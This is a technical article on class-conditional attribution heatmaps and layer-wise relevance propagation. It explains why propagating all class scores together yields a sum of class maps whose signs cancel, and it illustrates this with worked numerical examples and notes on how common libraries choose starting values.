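# Class-conditional attribution heatmaps and the meaning of relevance signs

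## Heatmaps, class scores and layer-wise relevance propagation

An attribution heatmap shows how much each part of an input contributed to a machine-learning model's output. For an image classifier, the heatmap is the same size as the image, and each pixel is usually red if it counted in favour of the output and blue if it counted against. But a classifier has one output for each class it can recognise, so a network that sorts handwritten digits has ten. The same stroke of ink may raise the score for 9 and lower the score for 4. Because a pixel can show only one colour, whoever computes the heatmap must choose which output the colours refer to. If the computation runs over all ten outputs at once, the heatmap still has red and blue areas, but the colours no longer mean "for" and "against" any particular digit.

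### From pixels to class scores

A neural network computes in layers of simple units. Each unit takes the numbers that the previous layer produced (the activations), multiplies each by a learned weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a nonlinear activation function. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is a common choice: it keeps a positive sum as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. Layer by layer, the pixels turn into more abstract features, and the last linear layer combines those features into one raw score per class:

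$$f_c(x)=\sum_i a_i\,w_{ic}+b_c$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $w_{ic}$ the weight that connects it to class $c$, and $b_c$ the bias of the class. The raw score $f_c$ is the logit of class $c$. A final step, the softmax, turns all the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_c=\frac{e^{f_c}}{\sum_k e^{f_k}}$$

A class's probability depends on the logits of all the classes, while its logit depends only on the features and on that class's own weights and bias. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give three classes probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the third logit rises to 2 and the other two stay the same, the first class's probability drops to 0.42. Attribution methods mostly explain the logit. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field by Sarpong and Commey (2026), defines the explained quantity for multi-class models as the target class's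 score before the softmax. A logit alone does not determine which class is predicted, because that also depends on the other logits.

### Sensitivity and contribution

A heatmap assigns a number $h_p$ to each pixel $p$ and displays it as a colour. The number can measure either sensitivity, which is how much the score would change if the pixel changed slightly, or contribution, which is the part of the present score that comes from the pixel. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) explains the difference with a picture of a car. Partial derivatives show which changes would make the image more or less car-like, but they don't show what in the existing image supports the label "car".

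For a linear score $f(x)=\sum_p w_p x_p$, the sensitivity to pixel $p$ is the weight $w_p$, and the pixel's contribution is $w_p x_p$. A pixel with weight 5 and value 0 has a sensitivity of 5 but contributes nothing. If its value is −1, its sensitivity is still 5 but its contribution is −5, so the two methods would give it opposite colours. Some versions of sensitivity analysis use $|w_p|$ or $w_p^2$, as *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) notes, and so discard the sign. The sensitivities are the same for every image, whereas the contributions vary with the image and add up to the score, apart from any bias.

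In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues require attributions to sum approximately to the model's output, reflect how the model uses the particular input, and have meaningful signs. For a classifier that separates urban scenes from all others, buildings and cars should get positive values and trees negative ones. Sensitivity analysis fails all three requirements even for a linear model, whereas the products of weights and inputs, $w_p x_p$, meet them.

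Contribution maps rest on an assumption about where the zero of the pixel scale lies, because a pixel whose value is zero contributes nothing to a linear score, whatever its weight. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) rescaled the images for some of their experiments on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They gave white pixels the value −1 and black pixels the value 1 so that the network could draw evidence from blank paper as well as from ink.

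Some experimental evidence supports preferring contributions. Samek, Binder and colleagues perturbed regions of photographs from three large image collections, following the order of importance in each heatmap, and found that layer-wise relevance propagation described the classifier's decisions better than sensitivity maps did. All five researchers had also worked on the original version of layer-wise relevance propagation. In addition, the test uses the ranking of the regions, and a good ranking does not establish that the blue parts of a map are evidence against the class.

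### Layer-wise relevance propagation, step by step

A linear model's formula shows each pixel's contribution to the score, but a deep network computes the score through many nonlinear layers and has no explicit sum over pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), introduced by Bach and colleagues, constructs such a sum by dividing the score among the units of the layer below, then dividing each of those amounts again, and so on down to the pixels. The signed amount assigned to a unit or pixel is its relevance.

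The method first runs the network forwards and stores all activations. It then starts at the output with a chosen score and works backwards. Let $R_j$ be the relevance of a unit $j$, and let $i$ run over the units that feed into it. In the basic propagation rule, the formula by which LRP divides relevance, each input has a contribution

$$z_{ij}=a_i\,w_{ij}$$

and, leaving the bias aside for a moment, these contributions sum to

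$$z_j=\sum_i z_{ij}.$$

Input $i$ receives from $j$ a share of the relevance in proportion to its contribution. Bach and colleagues call this share a message:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

A unit usually feeds into several units above it and so gets several messages. Its relevance is their sum:

$$R_i=\sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}$$

The activation function requires no calculation on the way back, because LRP passes relevance through it unchanged.

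Suppose a unit has two inputs with activations 2 and 1 and weights 3 and −2. Their contributions are 6 and −2, which sum to 4. If the unit has a relevance of 2, the first input receives $\tfrac{6}{4}\cdot 2=3$ and the second receives $\tfrac{-2}{4}\cdot 2=-1$, which again add up to 2. The first input receives 150 per cent of the unit's relevance because the second input's negative contribution reduces the sum.

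If the same unit instead has a relevance of −2, which can happen when it lowers the score that LRP is explaining, the messages become −3 and 1. Both signs flip, although the activations and weights are unchanged. The sign of an input's relevance therefore depends on the input and on everything between it and the output, including which output the backward pass started from.

That the amounts in the example add up again is no accident. For any layer,

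$$\sum_i R_i=\sum_i\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}R_j=\sum_j R_j\,\frac{\sum_i z_{ij}}{z_j}=\sum_j R_j .$$

This property is called conservation. Because it holds at each step, the relevances of all pixels sum to the relevance at the output, so one can read a heatmap as a breakdown of the score by pixel.

With biases, relevance is no longer exactly conserved. Bach and colleagues show that when $z_j$ includes a bias $b_j$, the messages from unit $j$ sum to $R_j(1-b_j/z_j)$, and the bias absorbs the rest. With a bias of 1, the unit in the example has $z_j=5$. If its relevance is also 5, the inputs get 6 and −2, a total of 4 instead of 5. A bias with the opposite sign to $z_j$ adds relevance that did not come from the layer above.

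Messages can also become very large when contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of 6 and −5.9 give $z_j=0.1$, so a relevance of 2 would turn into messages of 120 and −118. To prevent this, Bach and colleagues add a small number ε to the denominator, or subtract it if $z_j$ is negative. This variant, called LRP-ε, loses some more relevance. Other propagation rules treat positive and negative contributions separately.

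Conservation alone does not make the colours meaningful. Bach and colleagues show this with a rule that distributes relevance in proportion to the absolute size of the contributions. Given contributions of 6 and −2 and a relevance of 4, the rule assigns the inputs 3 and 1. The total is still 4, but the input that reduced the sum appears in red. They therefore present LRP as a set of constraints that many different rules can satisfy, and argue for particular rules on further grounds. Similarly, *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) treats the rule for each layer as a design choice that LRP users should justify.

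### Four related methods

Gradient times input multiplies the derivative of the score with respect to each input by the value of that input, $x_i\,\partial f_c/\partial x_i$. For a linear model this is the contribution $w_i x_i$. In a ReLU network it gives the same map as LRP-ε with a negligible ε, which *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) states as a theorem. To see why, let $g_j$ be the derivative of the score with respect to the activation $a_j$, and suppose that $R_j=a_j g_j$ holds in one layer. An active ReLU unit has $a_j=z_j$, so its message to input $i$ is $a_i w_{ij} g_j$. The messages from all units $j$ sum to $a_i g_i$, so the relation also holds in the next layer down. Sarpong and Commey state the equivalence for networks without biases, but the argument also works with biases if $z_j$ includes them.

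Integrated gradients compares the input with a baseline $x'$, for instance a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from baseline to input and multiplies the average by the difference between the two:

$$(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

The resulting values sum to $f_c(x)-f_c(x')$, so they account for a difference between two scores of the same class.

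Shapley values come from cooperative game theory. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the change in the score when $i$ is added, averaged over all possible orders of adding the features one at a time to an empty set. Computing it requires a definition of the score when some features are absent, for example by replacing them with baseline values or averaging over likely ones. Different definitions can give different Shapley values for the same prediction.

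Grad-CAM uses the feature maps of an image network's last convolutional layer, which are coarse grids showing where each learned filter responds. *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results* (2018) describes how Grad-CAM takes the derivatives of a class score with respect to each feature map, averages them into one weight per map, and combines the maps using these weights. The resulting heatmap has a much lower resolution than the image.

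These methods all start from a single number, the score $f_c$, so they normally require someone to choose the class $c$ first. Fixing the class does not make the methods agree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### How the choice of class entered the literature

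In 2015, Bach and colleagues began by defining the signs of relevance for a classifier with one output. A positive score means that a structure, such as a cat, is present, and a negative score means that it is absent. Positive relevance is then evidence for the cat and negative relevance is evidence against it, so it is clear which class the colours refer to. For their digit networks, which have ten outputs, they computed a separate heatmap for each digit, starting from the last linear layer and leaving out the softmax.

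Later papers include this choice in their descriptions of the method. *What is relevant in a text document?*, a study of text classifiers, redistributes the score for each possible target class separately. *Explaining the Unique Nature of Individual Gait Patterns with Deep Learning* (2018) selects one class output and sets the starting relevance of all others to zero. In *AudioMNIST* (2018), which applies LRP to recordings of spoken digits, the user specifies the starting relevance.

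In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023), Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) extend LRP so that it can also follow the relevance of chosen hidden units. In Supplementary Note B, they first consider the simpler case of the output layer. They write that if all outputs are propagated back simultaneously, the heatmap is no longer tied to any class and indicates only that a feature has some unspecified importance, which they illustrate with MNIST digits.

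## How the backward pass starts, and why the maps of all classes add up

A propagation rule describes how relevance moves from one layer to the one below. The output layer has no layer above it, so each output needs a starting value before the first backward step. These values form the initial relevance, a vector with one entry per class, and determine which class the heatmap explains.

### Choosing the initial relevance

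To explain a class $y$, Achtibat and colleagues start with

$$R_j=\delta_{jy}\,f_j(x)$$

$\delta_{jy}$ is the Kronecker delta, which is 1 if $j=y$ and 0 otherwise. The chosen class therefore starts with its logit as its relevance, and all other classes start with zero. With logits of 4, 2 and −3 for three classes A, B and C, the initial relevance is (4, 0, 0) for A and (0, 0, −3) for C. Achtibat and colleagues describe this as masking the unwanted outputs, and the result is a class-conditional map. The mask affects only the backward pass and leaves the logits unchanged.

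*Tutorial* (Montavon, 2016), a guide to programming LRP in Python, applies the mask in one line of code. The line multiplies the ten output scores of a handwritten-digit network by a vector with a 1 at the correct digit and a 0 everywhere else. For an image of a 1, the network gives the correct digit a score of 27.0, but it also gives 13.0 to the 7, 8.1 to the 8, 5.3 to the 4 and 2.3 to the 9. These four scores add up to 28.7, so without the mask, more than half of the relevance would start at the wrong digits, although the network classifies the image correctly.

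Montavon also explains the class "castle" for a photograph, using VGG-16, an image network with 1,000 classes. "Castle" scores highest at 11.0, "church" scores 9.5, and "street sign" and "traffic light" score about 7.1 each. In the masked map, a traffic sign in the photograph is blue because it lowers the castle score. Without the mask, the result would also include the maps for "street sign" and "traffic light", and the same pixels probably count in favour of those classes.

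Anyone interested in several classes can run the backward pass once for each. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) does this for a network that predicts how active a DNA sequence is in different cell types. Each pass starts at the output for one cell type, so each hidden unit gets a separate relevance value for every cell type.

### Why the maps add up

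In the basic propagation rule, unit $i$ receives the share $s_{ij}=z_{ij}/z_j$ of the relevance of unit $j$. This share contains only activations and weights, and they are fixed once the forward pass is over. It is the same however much relevance arrives at $j$, and whichever class that relevance came from. The relevance of unit $i$ is

$$R_i=\sum_j s_{ij}\,R_j$$

and one layer further down, unit $h$ receives

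$$R_h=\sum_i s_{hi}\,R_i=\sum_j\Bigl(\sum_i s_{hi}\,s_{ij}\Bigr)R_j .$$

The bracket again contains only quantities from the forward pass. Repeating the step down to the pixels gives, for a pixel $p$ and an initial relevance $r_c$ for each class $c$,

$$R_p=\sum_c m_{pc}\,r_c .$$

To obtain $m_{pc}$, one multiplies the shares along each path through the network from class $c$ to pixel $p$, then adds the products. The relevance of every pixel is thus a linear function of the initial relevance.

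With the mask, only one term of the sum is left, and the class-conditional map is $R_p(x|y)=m_{py}\,f_y(x)$. Without the mask, every class starts with its own logit:

$$R_p^{\text{all}}=\sum_c m_{pc}\,f_c(x)=\sum_c R_p(x|c)$$

So the all-class map is exactly the sum of the class-conditional maps, pixel by pixel.

In *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) write the same relation as a product of matrices. LRP multiplies a vector $q$ of output weights by each layer's matrix of shares in turn. The chain rule computes a gradient in the same way, but with matrices of derivatives. Their backward pass starts from $q$, whose entries sum to one, instead of the logits. The maps still add up, but each class enters the sum with a different weight.

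The argument holds even when relevance isn't conserved. LRP-ε loses some relevance in each layer and biases absorb some, but the forward pass alone determines what share is lost. The argument also applies to rules that treat positive and negative contributions separately. It would fail for a rule whose shares depended on the relevance itself, such as one that discarded all negative relevance during the backward pass.

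When several classes are propagated together, their relevances are added inside the network, before there is any heatmap. If a hidden unit receives a relevance of 2 from one class and −2 from another, its total relevance is zero and it passes nothing on to its inputs. No later processing of the heatmap can separate the two contributions.

### A worked example

An example classifier has three features, three classes (A, B and C), and no hidden layers or biases. Each feature has the value 1, so each contribution equals the corresponding weight. LRP therefore gives feature $i$ the relevance $(z_{ic}/f_c)\cdot f_c=z_{ic}$ for class $c$, so the contributions are the class-conditional maps.

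| Map | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Class A | 4 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| Class B | −2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Class C | −2 | −2 | 1 | −3 |
| All classes | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Each class map sums to the logit of that class. The network predicts A, mainly because of feature 1, which adds 4 to A's logit and subtracts 2 from each of the others. In the all-class map, feature 1 gets zero relevance, and so does feature 2, the main evidence for B. Feature 3 gets all the relevance, although it has the same effect on all three logits and so cannot help to choose between the classes.

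Checking conservation does not reveal this, because the all-class map correctly sums to 3, the total of the three logits.

If the three features were the last hidden layer of a deeper network, LRP would pass the numbers in the table on to the layers below. In a joint pass, only the relevance of 3 at feature 3 would be passed down, so any pixel that feeds only into features 1 and 2 would be blank in the heatmap.

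Under a different propagation rule, the maps still add up, but to a different all-class map. For example, if the rule divides each class's relevance among the positive contributions only, the map for A is (3.2, 0, 0.8) and the map for B is (0, 1.5, 0.5). For C, the only positive contribution comes from feature 3, which gets the whole logit, so the map is (0, 0, −3). The all-class map is then (3.2, 1.5, −1.7), in which feature 3 appears as negative evidence although it raises every logit.

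### Different starting values for all classes

"All classes at once" doesn't specify a single map, because it leaves open how much relevance each class starts with. Under the basic rule, four plausible choices give four different results in the example:

| Starting values | Initial relevance (A, B, C) | Resulting map |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | (4, 2, −3) | (0, 0, 3) |
| Positive logits only | (4, 2, 0) | (2, 2, 2) |
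| 1 for every class | (1, 1, 1) | (0.67, 1.92, 0.42) |
| Softmax probabilities | (0.88, 0.12, 0.001) | (0.76, −0.04, 0.28) |

For a single class with a positive logit, starting the pass with the logit or with 1 makes little difference. The map for A changes from (4, −1, 1) to (1, −0.25, 0.25), and the two look identical if each map's colour scale adjusts to its largest value. But the scale matters when the maps are added, because starting every class with 1 gives B's map the same total relevance as A's, although A's logit is twice as large.

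If a class has a negative logit, starting the backward pass with 1 instead of the logit also changes the signs. When the pass starts with C's logit of −3, the map is (−2, −2, 1), and features 1 and 2 are blue because they lower C's score. When it starts with 1, the map is (0.67, 0.67, −0.33). Features 1 and 2 are now red, although they still count against C, because the values are shares of the logit and a negative contribution to a negative total is a positive share.

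Starting every class at 1 can also let a class with a logit close to zero dominate the all-class map. If feature 3 contributed 3.9 to C instead of 1, C's logit would be −0.1 and its shares would be 20, 20 and −39. The all-class map would then be (20, 21.25, −38.25), which is almost entirely C's map, even though the features' contributions to C nearly cancel. With the logits as starting values, the map would be (0, 0, 5.9).

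The row with only positive logits is included because Montavon's code for the digit network applies an extra ReLU to the output scores, which replaces negative scores with zero. He notes that this doesn't affect the explanation of a class with a positive score. But if someone removed the mask from this code, the classes with negative logits would be missing from the sum, and in the example all three features would get the same relevance. If someone used the code to explain a class with a negative score, the map would be zero everywhere.

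Starting with probabilities gives a map that is mostly A's, because A has a probability of 88 per cent. However, the negative value of feature 2 almost disappears, because B's part of the sum adds 0.18 to A's −0.22.

Some methods deliberately let the other classes influence the start of the backward pass. *Visualization of Supervised and Self-Supervised Neural Networks via Attribution Guided Factorization* (2020) keeps the target class's logit and replaces every other class's logit with a reduced copy of it. The copy is larger when the class's original logit is closer to the target's. The method then applies a softmax and multiplies the derivative of the target's new probability by the activations of the layer below to get the first relevance values. This is meant to keep the predicted class from dominating the explanation of another class. The colours still refer to one target class, unlike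 in a plain sum over all classes.

### The demonstration on handwritten digits

In their MNIST figure, Achtibat and colleagues compare heatmaps for individual digits with one for all ten outputs. They describe the heatmap for all outputs as a superposition of the class-specific ones.

They explain the loss of class-specific meaning by comparing the output layer with the hidden layers. LRP always passes relevance from all the units in a layer to the layer below at once. The layer below receives a weighted superposition of the maps of the units above, in which the role of each unit is no longer visible. At the output, users normally avoid this by selecting one class whose meaning they know. Propagating all the outputs together mixes their maps too, even though the output layer is the only one where every unit already has a label.

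The figure illustrates the point but doesn't measure anything. The claim that the maps add up needs no measurement because it follows from the propagation rule. A few example digits cannot show how much the all-class map of a typical image differs from the map of the predicted class. That difference depends on the logits and on how much the class maps overlap.

The addition would also be hard to check by eye. Software often scales the colours of each heatmap to its own largest value, so a faint map and a strong one can look equally bright. Reproducing the sum requires adding the relevance values before any scaling.

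### Which other methods have the same property

Gradient-times-input maps add up exactly, because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. Integrated gradients averages derivatives along a path, so its maps also add up if all classes use the same baseline. Shapley values add up if every class uses the same definition of an absent feature. When a feature joins the set, the change in the summed score is the sum of the changes in the individual scores, and averaging over all orders preserves this. If a program estimates Shapley values from a random sample of orders, it must use the same sample each time, or the sum will only be approximate.

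Gradient times input again gives (0, 0, 3) for the example. Integrated gradients and Shapley values give the same result with a baseline of zero for all features, because the example is linear.

For these three methods, the all-class map is zero everywhere if the outputs are probabilities instead of logits, because probabilities sum to one for every input and no feature can change their sum. In the example, gradient times input gives feature 1 about 0.633 for the probability of A, −0.629 for B and −0.004 for C, which sum to zero. LRP with the probabilities as starting values doesn't vanish in this way, because its backward pass begins below the softmax.

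Class maps do not add up for methods that discard negative values. The original version of Grad-CAM ends with a ReLU, which sets the negative parts of the heatmap to zero. In the example, a final ReLU gives (4, 0, 1) for A, (0, 3, 1) for B and (0, 0, 1) for C, which add up to (4, 3, 3). Adding the classes first gives (0, 0, 3), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Everything before the ReLU is linear, so Grad-CAM maps without it do add up. In Captum, a library of attribution methods for PyTorch, the ReLU is optional and off by default.

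Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient, sets negative signals to zero at every ReLU unit during the backward pass. If a hidden unit receives a signal of 2 from one class and −2 from another, separate passes let through 2 and 0, a total of 2. In a joint pass, the signals cancel and nothing gets through. Removing a final step would not make the class maps add up to the joint map, because the clipping happens throughout the network.

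### How software chooses the starting values

A user may compute an all-class map without intending to. Most of these methods rely on automatic differentiation, the part of a machine-learning library that computes gradients, and a gradient is defined for a single number. Libraries differ in how they handle a whole vector of class scores.

According to TensorFlow's *Introduction to gradients and automatic differentiation*, the gradient of several targets is the gradient of their sum. In the guide's example, the outputs $3x$ and $4x$ have gradients of 3 and 4, and the function returns 7. Someone who forgets to select a class and multiplies the result by the input gets no error message, only the all-class map, which is (0, 0, 3) in the running example. If the model ends in a softmax, the result is zero apart from rounding errors.

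In PyTorch, the same mistake produces the error "grad can be implicitly created only for scalar outputs". For a non-scalar output, *torch.autograd.backward* requires an additional vector with one weight for each entry. To explain a class, this vector should be the mask, with a 1 for that class and zeros elsewhere.

However, the most obvious way to get rid of the error produces the all-class map. PyTorch's suggestion is to sum the vector before differentiating, which is equivalent to using weights of one. An answer in the forum thread *Grad can be implicitly created only for scalar outputs* recommends passing a vector of ones or taking the mean. Both pieces of advice concern error or loss values in training, where the user normally wants a sum over examples. If the vector contains class logits, the sum gives the all-class map, and the mean gives the same map divided by the number of classes.

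Summing over a batch of images is usually harmless, even for heatmaps. The score of one image doesn't normally depend on the pixels of another, so each image still gets its own gradient. The same point appears in TensorFlow's documentation about calculations that treat each element independently. But the scores of different classes depend on the same pixels, so the safe order is to select each image's class score first and then sum over the images.

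Starting with a vector of ones also has different effects in a gradient pass and in LRP. If a gradient pass starts with ones, multiplying the resulting gradient by the input gives (0, 0, 3), the same result as LRP started with the logits. If LRP starts with ones, the result is (0.67, 1.92, 0.42). The two are easy to confuse because programmers often implement LRP as a modified gradient pass. If such a program passes back relevance instead of the gradient, a vector of ones sets the relevance of every class to 1.

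Libraries written for attribution make the choice more visible. Captum's LRP function takes a "target" argument, the index of the output to explain, which in classification is usually the target class. It is empty by default because a model with a single output doesn't need it. In the forum thread *How to use Captum on a network with matrix output*, a user reports getting a message to specify a target after running Captum's integrated gradients without one on a network with several outputs.

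Xplique, a library from the research project DEEL, selects the class to explain with a vector that has a 1 for that class. According to its documentation, replacing the 1 with −1 shows what counts against the class. For a linear method, this only swaps red and blue, so the map for A changes from (4, −1, 1) to (−4, 1, −1). But if the method hides negative values, for example with a final ReLU, the −1 makes them visible. A's map then changes from (4, 0, 1) to (0, 1, 0), which reveals feature 2.

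Achtibat and colleagues published their own implementation, zennit-crp, which builds on the LRP library Zennit. Their equations start the backward pass from the chosen output's logit. Users of any LRP library can check which starting value it uses by adding up an unscaled map. With a conserving rule and no biases, the total is the class's logit if the pass started from the logit (4 for class A in the example) and 1 if it started from 1. Biases or a large ε change this total. The test is less reliable for an all-class map, because the logits may happen to add up to the number of classes. In the example, the three logits add up to 3, so starting from the logits and starting from ones give the same total.

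## What a sign means for one class, and how the sum loses it

In a class-conditional map, a positive value means the feature, in its present state, raises the chosen class's score, and a negative value means it lowers that score. In *Deep Relevance Regularization*, Etmann, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) require this of the maps they use to study how a network recognises tumour types from mass spectra. Large positive values should mark strong evidence for a class, large negative values should mark strong evidence against it, and values near zero should mark parts of the spectrum that hardly matter.

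For a linear model, "raises" has an exact meaning. Feature 1 of the running example contributes 4 to A's logit, and setting the feature to zero lowers the logit by 4. In a deep network, the sign and size of a relevance value describe how the network computed the score for this input, but they don't always predict how the score would change if the input changed. For example, if a ReLU unit receives contributions of 6 and −2 and passes its activation of 4 straight to the output, LRP assigns 6 and −2 to the two inputs. Without the first input, the sum would be −2, the ReLU would return zero, and the score would fall by 4 instead of 6. If the contributions were 6 and −8, the unit would be inactive and both inputs would get zero relevance, although removing the second would raise the score to 6.

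A map can also be mostly red when the network gives the class a low probability. In the example, B's map has a positive total of 2, but B's probability is only 0.12. Samek and colleagues note that LRP was originally a method for classifiers with a single yes-or-no output, where a score of zero means maximal uncertainty. A network with many classes learns only to give the correct class the highest score, and they expect its point of maximal uncertainty to be a positive score.

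### One feature with several signs

Because the sign refers to one class, the same feature can correctly be red in one map and blue in another. Samek and colleagues show this with a handwritten 3. The digit has no stroke on its left side, and this gap, together with the horizontal bar, is strong evidence for a 3. When they start the backward pass at the output for 9 instead, the upper part of the gap is blue, meaning it counts against a 9, because a 9 needs a stroke there to close its loop. The lower part is red, because a 9 has no stroke there either.

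The same thing happens with features that have nothing to do with the task. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained a network to distinguish smiling from non-smiling faces in the CelebA collection of celebrity photographs. They added a watermark to the bottom right of every image, making it bolder in most of the smiling images and more transparent in most of the others. A bold watermark became strong positive evidence for "Smiling", and for some images the network seems not to use the mouth at all. In the "Not Smiling" heatmap for one non-smiling face with a bold watermark, the mouth is positive and the watermark is negative. Delzer and Bender suggest that the watermark may have led to a wrong classification.

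Finding shortcuts like this is one of the main practical uses of heatmaps. Delzer and Bender mention a network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that relied on hospital-specific markers in the images instead of the lungs. Adding the maps of all classes could hide such a shortcut. If the watermark raised the logit for "Smiling" by 3 and lowered the logit for "Not Smiling" by 3, its relevance would sum to zero, and that corner of the image would look as if it had no effect on the output. Automated searches would miss it too. Spectral relevance analysis, for example, groups many heatmaps by similarity to reveal the strategies a network has learned, so it cannot detect a watermark that is blank in all of them.

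The difference between classes also matters when repairing a network. P-ClArC, one of the methods Delzer and Bender tested, removes an unwanted feature from the network's hidden representation of every image. They warn that this may reduce accuracy, because a feature that misleads the network about one class can be legitimate evidence for another.

The classes in these examples compete, but opposite signs also occur without competition. The DNA network in *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* predicts how accessible a stretch of zebrafish DNA is in each of 12 embryonic cell types, and all 12 outputs can rise together. A hidden unit has positive relevance for a cell type if it raises the prediction for that type, and negative relevance if it lowers the prediction.

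The researchers use the sign to find out what a unit responds to. For one unit and one cell type, they rank DNA sequences by signed relevance, keep the top 500, and look for recurring patterns, keeping positive and negative contributions separate. Units in the first layer match the binding patterns of proteins with known roles in the corresponding cell types, such as GATA2 in the endoderm and TFAP2E in the neural crest. If the researchers summed relevance over all the cell types, they could not make this check, because there would be no particular cell type to compare with the biological literature. The sum would probably also mostly reflect what the cell types have in common, which accounts for about 94 per cent of the signal according to the paper.

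### What adding the maps does to the signs

In the running example, the class maps are (4, −1, 1) for A, (−2, 3, 1) for B and (−2, −2, 1) for C, and the all-class map is (0, 0, 3). One can test whether the all-class map identifies the important features by setting features to zero and recomputing the probabilities.

| Input | Logits (A, B, C) | Probabilities (A, B, C) | All-class relevance of what is missing |
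|---|---|---|---:|
| Complete | (4, 2, −3) | (0.88, 0.12, 0.001) | – |
| Without feature 1 | (0, 4, −1) | (0.02, 0.98, 0.007) | 0 |
| Without feature 2 | (5, −1, −1) | (0.995, 0.002, 0.002) | 0 |
| Without feature 3 | (3, 1, −4) | (0.88, 0.12, 0.001) | 3 |
| Without features 1 and 2 | (1, 1, 1) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0 |

Feature 1 has zero relevance in the all-class map, but removing it lowers the probability of A from 0.88 to 0.02, and the network then predicts B. Its relevance is 4 for A and −2 for each of the other classes, and these sum to zero. Feature 2 also has zero relevance, although removing it makes the network almost certain of A. In the all-class map, both features look the same as a feature with no connection to the output.

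Feature 3 shows the opposite error, false emphasis. It has all the relevance in the map, but removing it lowers every logit by 1 and changes none of the probabilities. If the network receives only feature 3, it gives each class a probability of one third.

When the values don't cancel exactly, the colour of the sum can be misleading. Suppose feature 2 contributes 4 to B instead of 3. Its relevance in the all-class map is now −1 + 4 − 2 = 1, so it appears in red, because it raises B's logit by more than it lowers the other two combined. The network still predicts A, with a probability of 0.73, and feature 2 still lowers A's logit. Someone who takes red to mean support for the prediction would be wrong, because removing feature 2 would raise A's probability to 0.995.

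The colour can even depend on a very improbable class. In the original example, C has a probability of less than 0.001. If feature 2 lowered C's logit by 3 instead of 2, feature 2's relevance in the sum would be −1 and it would turn blue, while A's probability would stay at 0.88. With more classes, the predicted class has even less influence on the colour. In a network with 1,000 classes, a feature might add 5 to the logit of the predicted class and subtract 0.01 from each of the others. Its all-class relevance would be 5 − 9.99 = −4.99, so it would appear in strong blue even though it strongly supports the prediction.

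Cancellation is not a peculiarity of these numbers, because the usual way of training a classifier encourages it. During training, the network minimises the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. The derivative of this loss with respect to the logit $f_c$ is $p_c-y_c$, where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. For the weight $w_{ic}$ in the last layer, the derivative is $a_i(p_c-y_c)$. Summed over the classes, this gives

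$$\sum_c a_i\,(p_c-y_c)=a_i\,(1-1)=0 .$$

Each step of ordinary gradient descent therefore changes the weights from feature $i$ to the different classes by amounts that add up to zero. The sum of these weights stays at its random starting value, or moves towards zero if training includes weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. Under the basic rule, the all-class relevance of feature $i$ in the last hidden layer is its activation multiplied by this sum, so it doesn't include what the last layer has learned about telling the classes apart. The result is not exact for optimisers such as Adam, which scale the change to each weight separately.

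### Maps of class probabilities

If the maps explain class probabilities instead of logits, the cancellation is complete for gradient times input, integrated gradients and Shapley values, because no feature can change the sum of the probabilities. If absent features have the value zero, the Shapley values in the running example are:

| Probability explained | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
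| Class A | 0.76 | −0.22 | 0 |
| Class B | −0.59 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Class C | −0.17 | −0.16 | 0 |
| All classes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The separate rows explain the classification well. Feature 1 supports A and opposes the other two classes, feature 2 supports B, and feature 3 has no effect. The values in A's row add up, apart from rounding, to the increase in A's probability from one third with no features to 0.88 with all of them. But the bottom row would be zero for any input and any network with a softmax, so a blank map of this kind is not evidence that the network ignored the input.

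With only two classes, the two probability maps are mirror images. Etmann and colleagues, whose network distinguishes breast from ovarian tumours, derive this from the gradients:

$$\nabla p_1=p_1(1-p_1)\,(\nabla f_1-\nabla f_2),\qquad \nabla p_2=-\nabla p_1 .$$

Whatever is red for one class is blue for the other, so a single map contains all the information. They still advise using logits, because the factor $p_1(1-p_1)$ is 0.25 when the network is undecided and only about 0.01 when it is 99 per cent sure, so a map of the probability fades as the network becomes more confident. Their method penalises large relevance values during training to make the network rely on fewer parts of the spectrum. Using probabilities would have concentrated that penalty on the examples the network was least certain about.

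The zero sum depends on the softmax. Some networks compute a separate probability for each label, so an image can be both "farmland" and "urban land". These probabilities don't have to sum to 1, so their maps don't have to sum to zero.

### Comparing colours between maps

Producing one map per class preserves the signs, but colour strength may still not be comparable between maps. With a conserving rule, the relevance in each map adds up to the score of its class. If two classes have the same score but the evidence for one covers a larger area, each pixel in that area gets less relevance.

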